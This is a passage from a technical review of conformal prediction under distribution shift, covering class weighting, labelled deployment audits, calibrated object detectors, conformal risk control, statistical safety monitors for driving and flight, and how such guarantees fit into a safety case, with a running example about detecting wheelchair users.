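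*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, by Pournaderi (2026), gives a high-confidence guarantee for average coverage. In its main example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the calibration population to about 1% of the deployment population, so its members have a weight of 21. Some earlier methods in effect divide the number of calibration examples by the largest weight, so 10,000 examples count as 476. With a 95% coverage target, Pournaderi divides instead by the average weight among the 5% of deployment cases with the largest weights. This average is 5.2, so the 10,000 examples count as about 1,900.

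We can conclude little about the subgroup itself from this. The sets may miss 5% of all cases, which could include the whole subgroup, and only about five of the 10,000 calibration examples belong to it. Pournaderi also shows that errors in the weights can lower coverage by up to half their average size. If the weights average 1 and are off by 0.2 on average, the loss can reach 10 percentage points. The labelled calibration data can't reveal this loss, because they would look the same whichever weights were right.

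### Weighting examples by their class

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) weight each calibration example by its class's share of the deployment data divided by that class's share of the calibration data. In the hospital district, the weights are 0.56 for cars, 4.2 for pedestrians and 20 for wheelchair users. With these weights, the 10,000 calibration images have an effective sample size of about 2,500. The macro-coverage method of Bhattacharyya and colleagues uses similar weights but treats all classes as equally common in deployment.

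The developer can estimate the new class shares from unlabelled images and the network's known error rates. Suppose the network labels 80% of people and 5% of cars as people. If it labels 35% of the images in a new district as people, the true share of people, s, satisfies 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.35, so s is 40%. The calculation assumes that the network's error rates for each class haven't changed. If fog makes it mistake more people for cars, the estimate will be too low.

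With the true weights, average coverage is at least 90%. For estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this only in the limit, as the amount of data used to estimate them grows without bound. In a test on wine-quality data, they changed the class shares from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction. With estimated weights, it was close to the target but slightly lower than with the true weights.

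Under label shift, separate thresholds for each class are the better choice if every class has enough calibration examples, because they keep an exact guarantee for each class and need no weights. Class weights are useful when some classes have too few examples, but they restore only average coverage.

Weighting by inputs cannot replace weighting by class when class frequencies change, because the label probabilities for the same input change too. A blurred figure may be a wheelchair user one time in 100 on an ordinary street but one time in five outside a hospital. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that changed only the frequencies of 60 classes. With a 90% target, coverage of the worst class was 89.2% with separate thresholds and 88.7% with a shared one. Weighting by inputs lowered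 worst-class coverage to 79.9%.

### Two deployments that look the same

Both kinds of weighting assume that something has stayed the same between calibration and deployment. Han and colleagues prove that without any such assumption, unlabelled deployment data aren't enough to choose good class thresholds.

Two cities' cameras could record exactly the same mix of images and still need different thresholds for wheelchair users. Suppose that in both cities, 0.5% of the images show wheelchair users clearly, and a threshold of 0.90 covers 90% of these. Another 0.5% show a low, blurred shape, with a score of 0.99 for "wheelchair user". In the first city, all the blurred shapes are pedestrians pushing prams, so 0.90 is the right threshold. In the second city, they are all wheelchair users and make up half of that class, so the threshold has to be at least 0.99.

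A method without labels from these cities receives the same data in both and has to treat them alike. To cover 90% of wheelchair users in the second city, it must include the label "wheelchair user" for at least 80% of the blurred shapes, even if it covers all the clear images. The method can be valid in both cities, but only by producing larger sets than necessary in the first, where none of the blurred shapes needs that label. Neither more unlabelled images nor more labelled images from the original streets would help.

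The result doesn't rule out methods that assume a particular kind of shift. Under label shift, for example, the score distribution of wheelchair users is the same everywhere, so the two cities can't both occur. But the developer has to justify the assumption with something other than unlabelled images.

### Labelling examples from the deployment

The alternative is to label some deployment data. Han and colleagues propose an audit that collects independent deployment examples of each of the K classes and calibrates each class on its own examples, using the binomial-tail threshold with an error probability of δ/(2K) per class. All classes then reach their target coverage with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the shift.

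The threshold for a class is finite only if it has at least

m ≥ ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α)

examples. For 20 classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 64 per class. The earlier joint guarantee for 20 classes needed only 57, because it used the whole of δ to guard against thresholds that are too low. The audit reserves half of δ for guarding against thresholds that are too high. The minimum is 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345.

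With so few examples, the sets may be far too big. Suppose the developer wants coverage in every class to exceed the target by no more than ε. Han and colleagues prove that the total number of labels must then grow in proportion to

K · ε⁻² · log K,

provided the developer fixes the number of labels per class in advance. The factor K is there because each class needs its own labels. Detecting a difference of size ε in coverage takes about 1/ε² examples, as in an opinion poll, and the logarithm comes from having to get all the classes right at once. The audit achieves this rate, and no other method of setting class thresholds can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

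For the 20 classes, keeping coverage between 90% and 95% takes roughly 1,000 examples per class, according to an exact binomial calculation. The simpler formula in the proof gives about 5,300. Lowering the upper limit to 92.5% would take roughly four times as many examples.

Rare classes require more labelling because their examples have to be found first. If one image in 200 shows a wheelchair user, finding 64 such images takes 12,800 labels on average. Han and colleagues simulated labelling randomly drawn examples from 345 classes, the most common of which was ten times as common as the rarest. They used 31,395 labels, exactly enough to give each class the 91 it needed if divided equally, but on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

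### Tests on new people, cameras and image styles

Han and colleagues also measured how well thresholds from the original data work after real shifts. For the first two rows of the table, they used recordings of 60 human actions (for example, as moving skeletons) and tested on new people or new camera angles. The third row uses five of these actions, recorded with a different sensor in another dataset. The other rows are for image classification with noise or a new visual style. In each pair of numbers, the first is for a shared threshold and the second is for separate thresholds. The target was 90%.

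| Change | Classes | Average coverage | Weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88.1% / 88.1% | 73.5% / 81.0% | 69.9% / 77.2% | 3.9 / 4.7 |
| New camera angle | 60 | 92.4% / 92.8% | 82.6% / 89.7% | 80.3% / 87.5% | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| New sensor and dataset | 5 | 50.1% / 49.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Noise added to photographs | 100 | 83.8% / 82.4% | 56.4% / 70.6% | 38.7% / 66.9% | 2.6 / 3.6 |
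| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% / 97.4% | 81.5% / 89.3% | 19.2% / 86.4% | 1.6 / 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 78.0% | 45.6% / 61.7% | 4.9 / 13.9 |

Average coverage was a poor guide to coverage of the worst class. When the data changed from clip art to photographs, a shared threshold covered 98.1% of all images but only 19.2% of one class. Separate thresholds usually raised coverage for the weakest classes, but not with the new sensor. When the data changed from sketches to photographs, they raised coverage for the worst class but lowered it across the weakest tenth of classes. According to Han and colleagues, one can't predict which of these outcomes will occur from the thresholds set on the original data.

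A modest number of labels from the deployment can be more useful than many old ones. In the test on new people, using ordinary separate thresholds, about 42 calibration examples per action from the new group gave the same coverage of the weakest tenth as about 334 from the original group. The high-confidence audit needed 74 examples per action for all its thresholds to be finite. Its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary separate thresholds at 79 examples per action, and 2.3 times as large at 149.

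### Predicting where the model fails

A developer who can label only a few hundred deployment examples may have to accept a different guarantee. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the labelled deployment data to train a second model, which predicts whether the old model's top guess is right, and uses the rest for calibration. One version turns the second model's output into better label probabilities and guarantees average coverage. The other forms overlapping groups, such as "images on which the old model is right at most 70% of the time", and uses the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to guarantee coverage in each group.

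The groups depend on predicted reliability, which may differ from true reliability. Zhou and colleagues bound the effect of this error on coverage. For example, if 20% of images are truly below a reliability cut-off and the second model puts 2% of all images on the wrong side of it, guaranteed coverage of the truly unreliable images falls from 90% to 79%.

The new method was tested on tissue images with and without tumours. The old model came from one hospital, and 10% of the deployment images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, all methods reached 90% average coverage, but ordinary conformal prediction under-covered the images on which the old model was unreliable. The new method improved coverage on those images with sets of similar size, whereas retraining the old model made the sets too large.

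The method pools all classes, so it needs far fewer labels than the class audit but gives no guarantee for any one class.

### Using the model's own guesses as labels

Pseudo-calibration needs no deployment labels at all. It treats the classifier's top guess for each deployment image as the true label and calibrates on these guesses. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, assume that class frequencies stay the same and that the images of each class change by a limited amount. They also assume that small changes in an image have a limited effect on the classifier. They prove that average coverage is then at least

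1 − α − (loss on the original data) − (sensitivity of the classifier × size of the shift).

The loss counts every wrong guess as 1 and every narrowly right guess as a fraction. With an 80% target, a loss of 0.10 and a shift term of 0.05, the guarantee is 65%.

Plain pseudo-calibration sets the threshold too low because the top guess always has the lowest score. Its sets contain at most one label unless the threshold is infinite, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the guess with a random label when the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. They tested this version on distorted images with a coverage target of 80%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it reached 90.9% coverage at a medium level of distortion, compared with 51.5% for calibration on the original data. On strongly distorted handwritten digits,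 it reached only 52.5%. Without labels for the distorted images, a developer could not have told whether coverage had met the target.

### Many frames of one person

Calibration data can also be misleading when deployment conditions haven't changed, if many of the examples show the same person or object. Suppose a developer has 1,000 video frames of one wheelchair user, all with nearly the same score. The threshold for the class is then close to that person's score. Another wheelchair user is as likely to score above it as below, so coverage of new people averages about 50%. Treating the frames as 1,000 independent examples in the binomial formula would give 95% confidence that coverage is at least 88%.

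The developer should count people instead of frames, and should also draw only one frame at random from each person or encounter. Otherwise, one person in a traffic jam could account for half of the frames. The audit by Han and colleagues also requires independent examples, so 64 frames of one person would not meet its minimum.

If frames of the same scene are in both the training and the calibration data, the network may have learned to recognise the person in them, which makes the calibration scores lower than the scores for strangers. Splitting the data by scene prevents this. When Han and colleagues tested on new people, their training and calibration recordings were separate but came from the same original group of people, which may be one reason why coverage fell.

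The right unit for splitting and counting depends on what will be new in deployment. If the system will run on the same vehicles in new scenes, the developer can split by scene. If it will run on new vehicles whose cameras differ, they have to split by vehicle, and if it will run in new cities, they have to split by site. This can leave very few units. With data from five vehicles, the developer has only five examples of how cameras differ, fewer than the nine needed for a finite threshold at 90% coverage. Splitting by site also can't make up for a lack of variety among the sites. If they are all in dry regions, the data can't show how the system will perform in snow.

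### What monitoring detects too late

A developer can also check coverage after deployment, but this takes time for a rare class. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 road users a day, including 50 wheelchair users, and staff label a random 1% of the images. If coverage of wheelchair users falls from 90% to 60%, staff will find only one wheelchair user every two days, on average, with which to detect the drop.

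Suppose the staff raise an alarm if the sets omit the right label for at least four of 13 labelled wheelchair users. This rule has a 3% chance of a false alarm if coverage is still 90%, and an 83% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. Collecting the 13 examples takes 26 days, during which the fleet meets 1,300 wheelchair users. After a fall to 60%, the sets omit the right label for about 520 of them, compared with 130 at 90% coverage. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with similar reliability would take about five months. Repeating the test every day would cause more false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule and more time.

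Monitoring the images is much faster because it needs no labels. A classifier trained to distinguish calibration images from new ones could detect snow within minutes, and the system could then warn the driver or return larger sets. But the classifier can't measure how far coverage has fallen, and it would detect no difference between the two cities with the blurred shapes.

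## From class labels to object detectors and safety monitors

So far, each image has shown one road user, and the task has been to classify that user. A real driver-assistance system first has to find the road users, and its camera may film an empty street or a crowd. An object detector draws a box around each person or vehicle it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Calibrating the labels doesn't help if the detector draws no box around a wheelchair user.

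Detection also lacks a fallback that classification has. An uncertain classifier can list every label, which guarantees that the right one is included. A detector can only select from the candidate boxes it has generated, so if none of them is near the wheelchair user, no threshold will make it detect that person.

### Margins around detected objects

Early conformal methods for detectors added safety margins to the boxes. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) used a 90% coverage target and 1,395 images from 25 French railway lines, on which they had marked 2,382 signals by hand.

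1. Run the detector on the calibration images and match its boxes with the true ones. Two boxes match if their overlap is a large enough share of the area they cover together. This share is called the intersection over union (IoU).
2. For each matched pair, measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on each of the four sides.
3. For each side, compute the usual conformal threshold of these distances, with a miscoverage level of 2.5%.
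4. Enlarge every new box by the four thresholds.

Each of a box's four sides falls short at most 2.5% of the time, so the probability that any side falls short is at most 10%. Before the correction, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. Margins in pixels raised this to 92.1%, and margins proportional to box size raised it to 89.4%. The proportional margins more than doubled the average box area. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) also found that ordinary detectors seldom enclose the whole object. Two of them scored 0.77% and 1.31% on a measure that requires full enclosure.

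Splitting a 10% miscoverage level equally among four sides leaves 2.5% for each, which raises the minimum number of examples needed for a finite threshold from 9 to 39. A rare class may not have that many. A developer can avoid the split by using the largest of the four distances as a single score.

The 90% coverage applies only to detected objects. Suppose the calibration images show 50 wheelchair users and the detector finds 30 of them. If the margins enclose 90% of those 30, only 27 of the 50 people, or 54%, have an adequate box. If the detector found only the ten easiest cases, coverage would still be about 90%, and the margins would probably be smaller. A stricter rule for matching predicted boxes to true boxes has the same effect, because it removes the worst predictions from the calibration set.

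### Limiting the share of missed objects

To include undetected objects in the guarantee, the developer can calibrate on whole images and measure the share of objects the detector misses in each. This share can be a fraction, such as one pedestrian out of three, but ordinary conformal prediction handles only errors that either happen or don't. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others introduced in 2022, allows any loss between 0 and a maximum B, as long as a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

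Let λ measure how cautious the system is, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration image i. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. If the developer also knew the new image's losses, they could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 images was at most α. This choice wouldn't depend on the order of the images. Since the images are exchangeable, the new one would be equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss would be at most α. The real rule replaces the new image's unknown loss with B, which is at least as large. It therefore gives the same λ or a larger one, and a larger λ can't increase the loss.

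If the loss is 1 when a prediction set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With 50 wheelchair users and α = 0.1, the losses can total at most 4.1, so the threshold can exclude four people, as before.

Suppose a developer has 99 images of pedestrians: 60 show one person, 30 show two and 9 show three. The system keeps every candidate box whose confidence is above some minimum, and a lower minimum is more cautious. The loss is the share of an image's pedestrians without a box, so the largest possible loss, B, is 1. For a target of 10%, the losses across the 99 images can total at most 9.

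| Minimum confidence | Images missing their only pedestrian | Images missing one of two | Images missing one of three | Total loss | (Total + 1)/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 12.5 | 13.5% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 9.5 | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8.0 | 9.0% |

If these are the only settings available, the developer has to use 0.2. At 0.3, the average loss in the sample is already below 10%, but not by enough to allow for the loss on the new image. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) gives the same rule for image segmentation, where the loss is the share of an object's pixels that the prediction misses.

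The guarantee doesn't limit the number of false boxes, and lowering the minimum confidence adds more. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study that used this rule to limit the share of lung nodules missed per scan. The resulting number of false detections varied substantially with how much the human annotators agreed on the nodules.

### Railway signals without a box

In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of 3,414 railway images. They kept the minimum confidence at 0.3 and used λ to enlarge the boxes. The loss was the share of an image's signals that the boxes didn't fully cover, and its target was 10%. The table compares these margins with margins calibrated on detected signals only. The numbers are square roots of the increase in area, so they show roughly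 how many times longer each side became.

| Detector | Calibrated on detected signals | Calibrated on all signals |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| DETR, retrained on railway images | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on railway images | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, original | 1.81 | No margin is large enough |
| YOLOv5m, original | 1.35 | No margin is large enough |

The retrained YOLOv5m looks best in the first column and worst among the usable detectors in the second. It drew few but accurate boxes. When missed signals were counted, its boxes had to be enlarged until they covered signals elsewhere in the image. Enlarging boxes could not correct the two original detectors because they drew none on too many images.

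DiffusionDet's boxes became 1.56 times as long when the loss was the uncovered share of each signal's area. They became 9.83 times as long under the stricter requirement that at least 75% of the signals be fully covered in 90% of images.

Even the second column may be too favourable. Andéol and colleagues collected the images by running a detector over the videos at a low confidence threshold and keeping only the frames where it found something. They then marked all visible signals in those frames by hand. Frames where the detector found nothing were left out of the calibration set, even if they contained a signal, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

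Calibrating the confidence threshold avoids some of these problems, because the detector can then add boxes instead of stretching existing ones. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) calibrates the confidence threshold first, then the margins and label sets. It checks labels mainly on the predicted box nearest to the true one, even if another box with less precise edges has a better label. Like the railway method, it doesn't limit false boxes.

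### Objects, images and scenes

A detector's miss rate averaged over images can differ greatly from its miss rate over all objects. Suppose 90 images show one pedestrian each, and the detector finds all of them. Another ten images show 20 pedestrians each, and it misses half of them in each image. The average miss rate per image is 5%, but the detector misses 100 of the 290 pedestrians, or 34%.

The developer can use the number of missed pedestrians as the loss instead, but this takes more data. If an image can contain up to 20 pedestrians, B is 20, and a target of 0.1 missed pedestrians per image needs at least 199 calibration images.

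Empty images also lower the average loss, since an image without signals had a loss of zero in the railway study. If half of the images are empty, a 10% average loss allows the detector to miss an average of 20% of the signals per image in the other half. If wheelchair users appear in 0.5% of images, a detector that misses every one of them has an average loss of only 0.5%, so the 10% guarantee would not protect them. The developer therefore has to calibrate the confidence threshold for "wheelchair user" only on images that contain at least one. In use, the same threshold applies to every image, so the system doesn't need to know in advance whether a wheelchair user is there.

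For a moving vehicle, the most useful unit may be a whole encounter with a pedestrian. A detector that misses 10% of frames could miss every pedestrian briefly, which may be harmless, or miss one pedestrian in ten throughout the approach. To tell these apart, the developer can set the loss to 1 if the detector fails to find the pedestrian while there is still time to brake, and to 0 otherwise. Then n is the number of encounters, which also avoids treating dependent frames as separate examples.

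### Conformal risk control for groups

Aldirawi and Guo apply the risk rule separately to each group, using only that group's examples and maximum loss. For disjoint groups, the proof above applies within each group. The guarantee can be too conservative when the loss depends on more than whether the set contains the true label.

The earlier example of diabetic eye disease shows why. The loss was the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set, or 4 if the set was empty, with a target of 0.1. Aldirawi and Guo repeatedly divided 2,428 photographs into calibration and test halves. With a shared threshold, the average loss for severe disease (grades 3 and 4) was 0.208. Using separate thresholds for healthy eyes, mild or moderate disease, and severe disease lowered it to 0.036 but increased the average set size for severe cases from 1.42 grades to 2.05.

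The new loss is far below the target because separate calibration ignores labels from other groups. For healthy eyes, it counts a loss of 4 whenever the set lacks grade 0. But the final set may contain grade 1, which makes the actual loss only 1. For this group, the loss counted in calibration was 0.098, while the actual loss was 0.057.

The same happens with overlapping groups. Aldirawi and Guo calibrated four such groups: grade 0, grades 1 to 3, grades 2 to 4, and grades 3 and 4. The final set was the union of the four groups' sets. Adding grades can't increase the loss, so all four guarantees still hold. The actual losses were between 0.036 and 0.058. Grade 3 alone had no guarantee, but its average loss was 0.041.

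Direct calibration is meant to remove this excess caution by measuring the loss on the complete set. For each group, the developer finds the smallest common threshold at which the complete sets meet the group's target, then uses the largest of these thresholds for all groups. In a simulation with three yes-or-no labels, the loss was the number of labels that the nearest combination in the set got wrong. Direct calibration reduced the average set size from 1.58 combinations to 1.31.

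On the eye photographs, direct calibration produced larger sets than the union, averaging 2.52 grades compared with 2.32. Severe cases needed a threshold close to the maximum, and direct calibration applied the same threshold to healthy eyes, whose average loss fell to 0.002, far below the target. Direct calibration therefore suits groups that need similar thresholds, while the union is better when one group is much harder than the rest. Aldirawi and Guo caution that they couldn't verify how the classifier had been trained, so the figures describe this collection of photographs and may not carry over to new patients.

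### Class-wise boxes in driving data

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested separate box margins for each class on three driving datasets. They trained one detector on KITTI and another on BDD, and also tested the BDD detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. There were 1,589 predictions for KITTI, 37,189 for BDD and 4,931 for CODA. One type of margin had a fixed width, and the other scaled with the detector's estimate of its uncertainty, so clear objects got tighter boxes. In each cell of the table, the first number is coverage and the second is the IoU of the enlarged box with the true one.

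| Dataset | Fixed, all classes together | Fixed, per class | Scaled, all classes together | Scaled, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% / 75.0% | 74% / 75.5% | 72% / 80.4% | 71% / 80.1% |
| BDD | 74% / 43.2% | 73% / 44.0% | 72% / 46.2% | 72% / 46.3% |
| CODA | 72% / 44.8% | 72% / 47.2% | 70% / 50.6% | 69% / 51.0% |

These coverage figures satisfy the guarantee, which was only 60% because the researchers allowed a 10% error rate on each of the four sides. Scaling improved the fit on all three datasets but lowered coverage by one to three points. Separate margins for each class changed little. Coverage stayed the same or fell by a point, although the paper's abstract reports an improvement.

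The averages can't show whether rare classes benefited, because they weight each class by its frequency. Ries and colleagues say that some classes had far fewer than the roughly 1,000 calibration examples that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, which may have made those classes' margins unstable. The data also include only the detector's predictions, so they leave out objects it didn't detect.

These tests used the true class to choose the margin, which a vehicle can't do. Ries and colleagues therefore tested a two-step method, which first computes a set of possible classes and then uses the widest margin of any class in it. With a 1% error level for the class, the sets on KITTI averaged 1.77 labels and contained the right one 99.85% of the time. Box coverage rose to 77% with fixed margins and 76% with scaled ones, but the IoU fell to 68.5% and 76.7%.

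If both steps are calibrated class by class, their combined coverage is at least 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4%, provided that errors in class and position tend to occur together. Without this assumption, the error levels of 1% and 40% add up to at most 41%, which guarantees 59% coverage. The researchers left BDD and CODA out of this test because they expected much larger class sets there, which would make the boxes too wide.

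### From detections to alarms

Some systems don't need to locate the object. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) builds an alarm on top of a detector and limits how often the alarm fails to sound when an image shows a fire. Deciding whether to sound the alarm is a classification problem with two labels.

A safety monitor can classify situations as "safe" or "unsafe" and raise an alarm whenever the prediction set contains "unsafe". The class-conditional coverage of "unsafe" is the share of unsafe situations that trigger an alarm. A 95% guarantee means the monitor misses at most 5% of unsafe situations on average. The developer needs only unsafe examples to set the threshold. Safe examples are useful for estimating the false alarm rate, which the guarantee does not limit.

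*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to warn drivers who were about to get too close to another vehicle. An existing model predicted where other road users would go, and the score was the predicted distance, with more weight on the direction of travel. nuScenes, a set of 952 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, provided only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Missed alarms stayed within the guaranteed limit, and false alarms were well below 1%.

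They also predicted when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. With a 5% limit on missed failures, the monitor missed 5% of failures and raised an alarm for 11% of successful grasps. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% of failures and raised an alarm for 4% of successful grasps. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the guarantee still held but the monitor raised an alarm for 90–95% of successful grasps, so a low rate of missed failures does not show that a monitor can tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

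Luo and colleagues argue that conformal prediction's average guarantee needs far less data than a high-confidence guarantee. They base the comparison on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, which would require about 600 unsafe examples for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. But the exact binomial calculation requires only 59. The average guarantee requires 19, so the high-confidence guarantee needs about three times as many examples.

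They also note that an average guarantee means more to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, than to a fleet operator, whose vehicles could all fail together. They reported little variation in missed-alarm rates between random splits of the data and took this as a sign that failures were not strongly correlated. However, they drew only one trajectory from each scene and shuffled the scenes, so the test couldn't reveal failures that cluster in one storm or city. The variation was also not so small, since the variance of 0.0014 at a 6% limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points.

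A guarantee for the class "unsafe" averages over many kinds of danger. If 4% of unsafe situations involve wheelchair users, a monitor with a 5% limit on missed detections could miss all of them unless the developer calibrates for them separately.

### An alarm before the limit

An alarm also has to come early enough. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. A flight counted as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the alarm had to sound at least 0.25 seconds before that. A later alarm counted as missed.

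The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from the three most recent readings. It then compares how far this prediction is from the nearest unsafe example and from the nearest safe one. The researchers calibrated it on 50 unsafe simulated flights, repeated this with ten datasets and tested on 500 flights. The share of missed alarms stayed below the chosen limit. They also report that most safe flights triggered no alarm over a range of limits, though a simpler score based on the predicted acceleration did at least as well.

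All these flights were simulations of one manoeuvre, in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other. The simulator drew each aircraft's properties at random from a known range. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if its properties are like another random draw from that range.

### A monitor for planned routes

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor with much less informative scores. In a driving simulator, they drew the vehicle's planned path on the camera image and asked a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. They used two such models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, without retraining either.

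The models' own answers were poor, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states and used its output as the score. They set a separate threshold for each label. To adapt each threshold to the scene, they gave more weight to calibration images that resembled the new one, and corrected the threshold using held-out examples of the same label. The table shows the share of unsafe frames that raised an alarm, for which the target was 90%, and the share of safe frames that raised a false alarm.

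| Method | Unsafe frames, Qwen | Safe frames, Qwen | Unsafe frames, Cosmos | Safe frames, Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Adapted to the scene, shared correction | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, same for every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Separate thresholds, adapted to the scene | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

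The full method came close to the target, but this is weak evidence for the guarantee, because separate thresholds without adaptation to the scene carry the same guarantee and fell about ten points short. With 2,489 unsafe test frames, chance could hardly explain such a gap if the frames were exchangeable. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that they were not, because many came from the same drives and the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios. Adapting to the scene made up for most of the shortfall in this test, but no theorem ensures that it will do so elsewhere, and the results were sensitive to the method's settings.

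The study also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from telling safe and unsafe frames apart more accurately and how much from raising more alarms. It doesn't report how many false alarms the simpler method would raise if its threshold were loose enough to catch 89.6% of the unsafe frames.

With Qwen, about one in four alarms in the test was genuine, because 16% of the frames were unsafe. Unsafe cases are much rarer in real driving. If one planned path in 1,000 led to a collision and the alarm rates for safe and unsafe cases stayed the same, the monitor would flag about half of all paths, and only about one alarm in 580 would be genuine.

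## What the guarantees can contribute to a safety case

A developer who wants to put a driver-assistance system on the road has to persuade someone else, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that it is safe enough. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. The developer divides a broad claim, such as "the vehicle does not endanger people in city traffic", into narrower ones and backs each with evidence. A coverage guarantee can support a narrower claim about the output of one component.

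### The strongest claim for one class

For wheelchair users, the most that a class-conditional guarantee can support is a claim like this one:

> In city traffic in dry or wet weather, version 4.2 of the system omits the label "wheelchair user" from its prediction set in at most 1% of encounters with wheelchair users (95% confidence).

Here α is 1% and δ is 5%, so the developer needs at least 299 independent encounters. The 1% is an average over all wheelchair users, so a particular user's chance of being covered may differ from 99%.

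The developer again counts whole encounters instead of video frames. An encounter's score could be the score of the label "wheelchair user" in the last frame that leaves enough time to brake. If the detector has drawn no box around the person by then, the score could be infinite.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "In city traffic in dry or wet weather" | Records of where, when and how the developer collected the encounters |
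| "Version 4.2" | Proof that the model, the camera software and the threshold have not changed since calibration |
| "Omits the label" | A test of the finished system on fresh encounters |
| "At most 1%" and "95%" | A rank for the threshold that the developer chose before seeing the scores |
| "Encounters" | Proof that the encounters are independent and include those in which the detector found nothing |
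| "Wheelchair users" | A written definition that predates calibration, and checks on the labels |

Label errors use up part of the permitted 1%. Suppose the labellers mistake one wheelchair user in 1,000 for a pedestrian. These people are missing from the class's calibration data, and in the worst case the system omits the right label for all of them. The developer therefore has to calibrate at 0.9% instead of 1%, which raises the minimum from 299 encounters to 332. If the labellers miss 1% of wheelchair users, no amount of data with such labels can support the claim. The worst case is a sensible assumption because label errors and model errors tend to fall on the same images. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) points out that images that are hard for people to label also tend to be hard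 for the model.

The version number matters because a threshold is valid only for the model that produced the scores. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on models from other companies, which may change them without notice. After an update, the developer has to calibrate again. They can reuse the old encounters if nobody used them to train or choose the new model. But each calibration has a 5% chance of failure, so after ten versions the chance that at least one broke the limit could be as high as 50%.

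If all the assumptions hold, the calibration data alone justify the claim. A separate test is still useful for finding violated assumptions, such as a software error or calibration images that slipped into the training data. Five omissions in 100 fresh encounters would be strong evidence against the claim, since five or more would occur in only about 0.3% of tests if the true rate were 1%. A test with no omissions is much less informative, because zero omissions in 100 encounters only shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%.

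### Why an assessor might want this evidence

Conventional aircraft software is certified by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. This doesn't work for a neural network, whose parameters come from training data and usually don't correspond to any requirement. Conformal prediction avoids this problem because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, it makes no assumptions about the model. An assessor can check the sampling, the labels and the ranking of scores without understanding the network.

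Class-conditional guarantees also suit safety requirements that can't be stated as an average error rate. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists an equal distribution of errors across classes as one property that a safety requirement may include. With a separate claim for each class, the assessor can see which classes have a guarantee and at what level.

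The method also makes a lack of data or poor recognition of a class hard to overlook. The label "wheelchair user" enters every prediction set if there are too few examples of the class, and it enters many of the sets for cars if the network recognises the class badly. An assessor needs no labelled data to measure how often the label appears, whereas high average coverage could conceal both problems.

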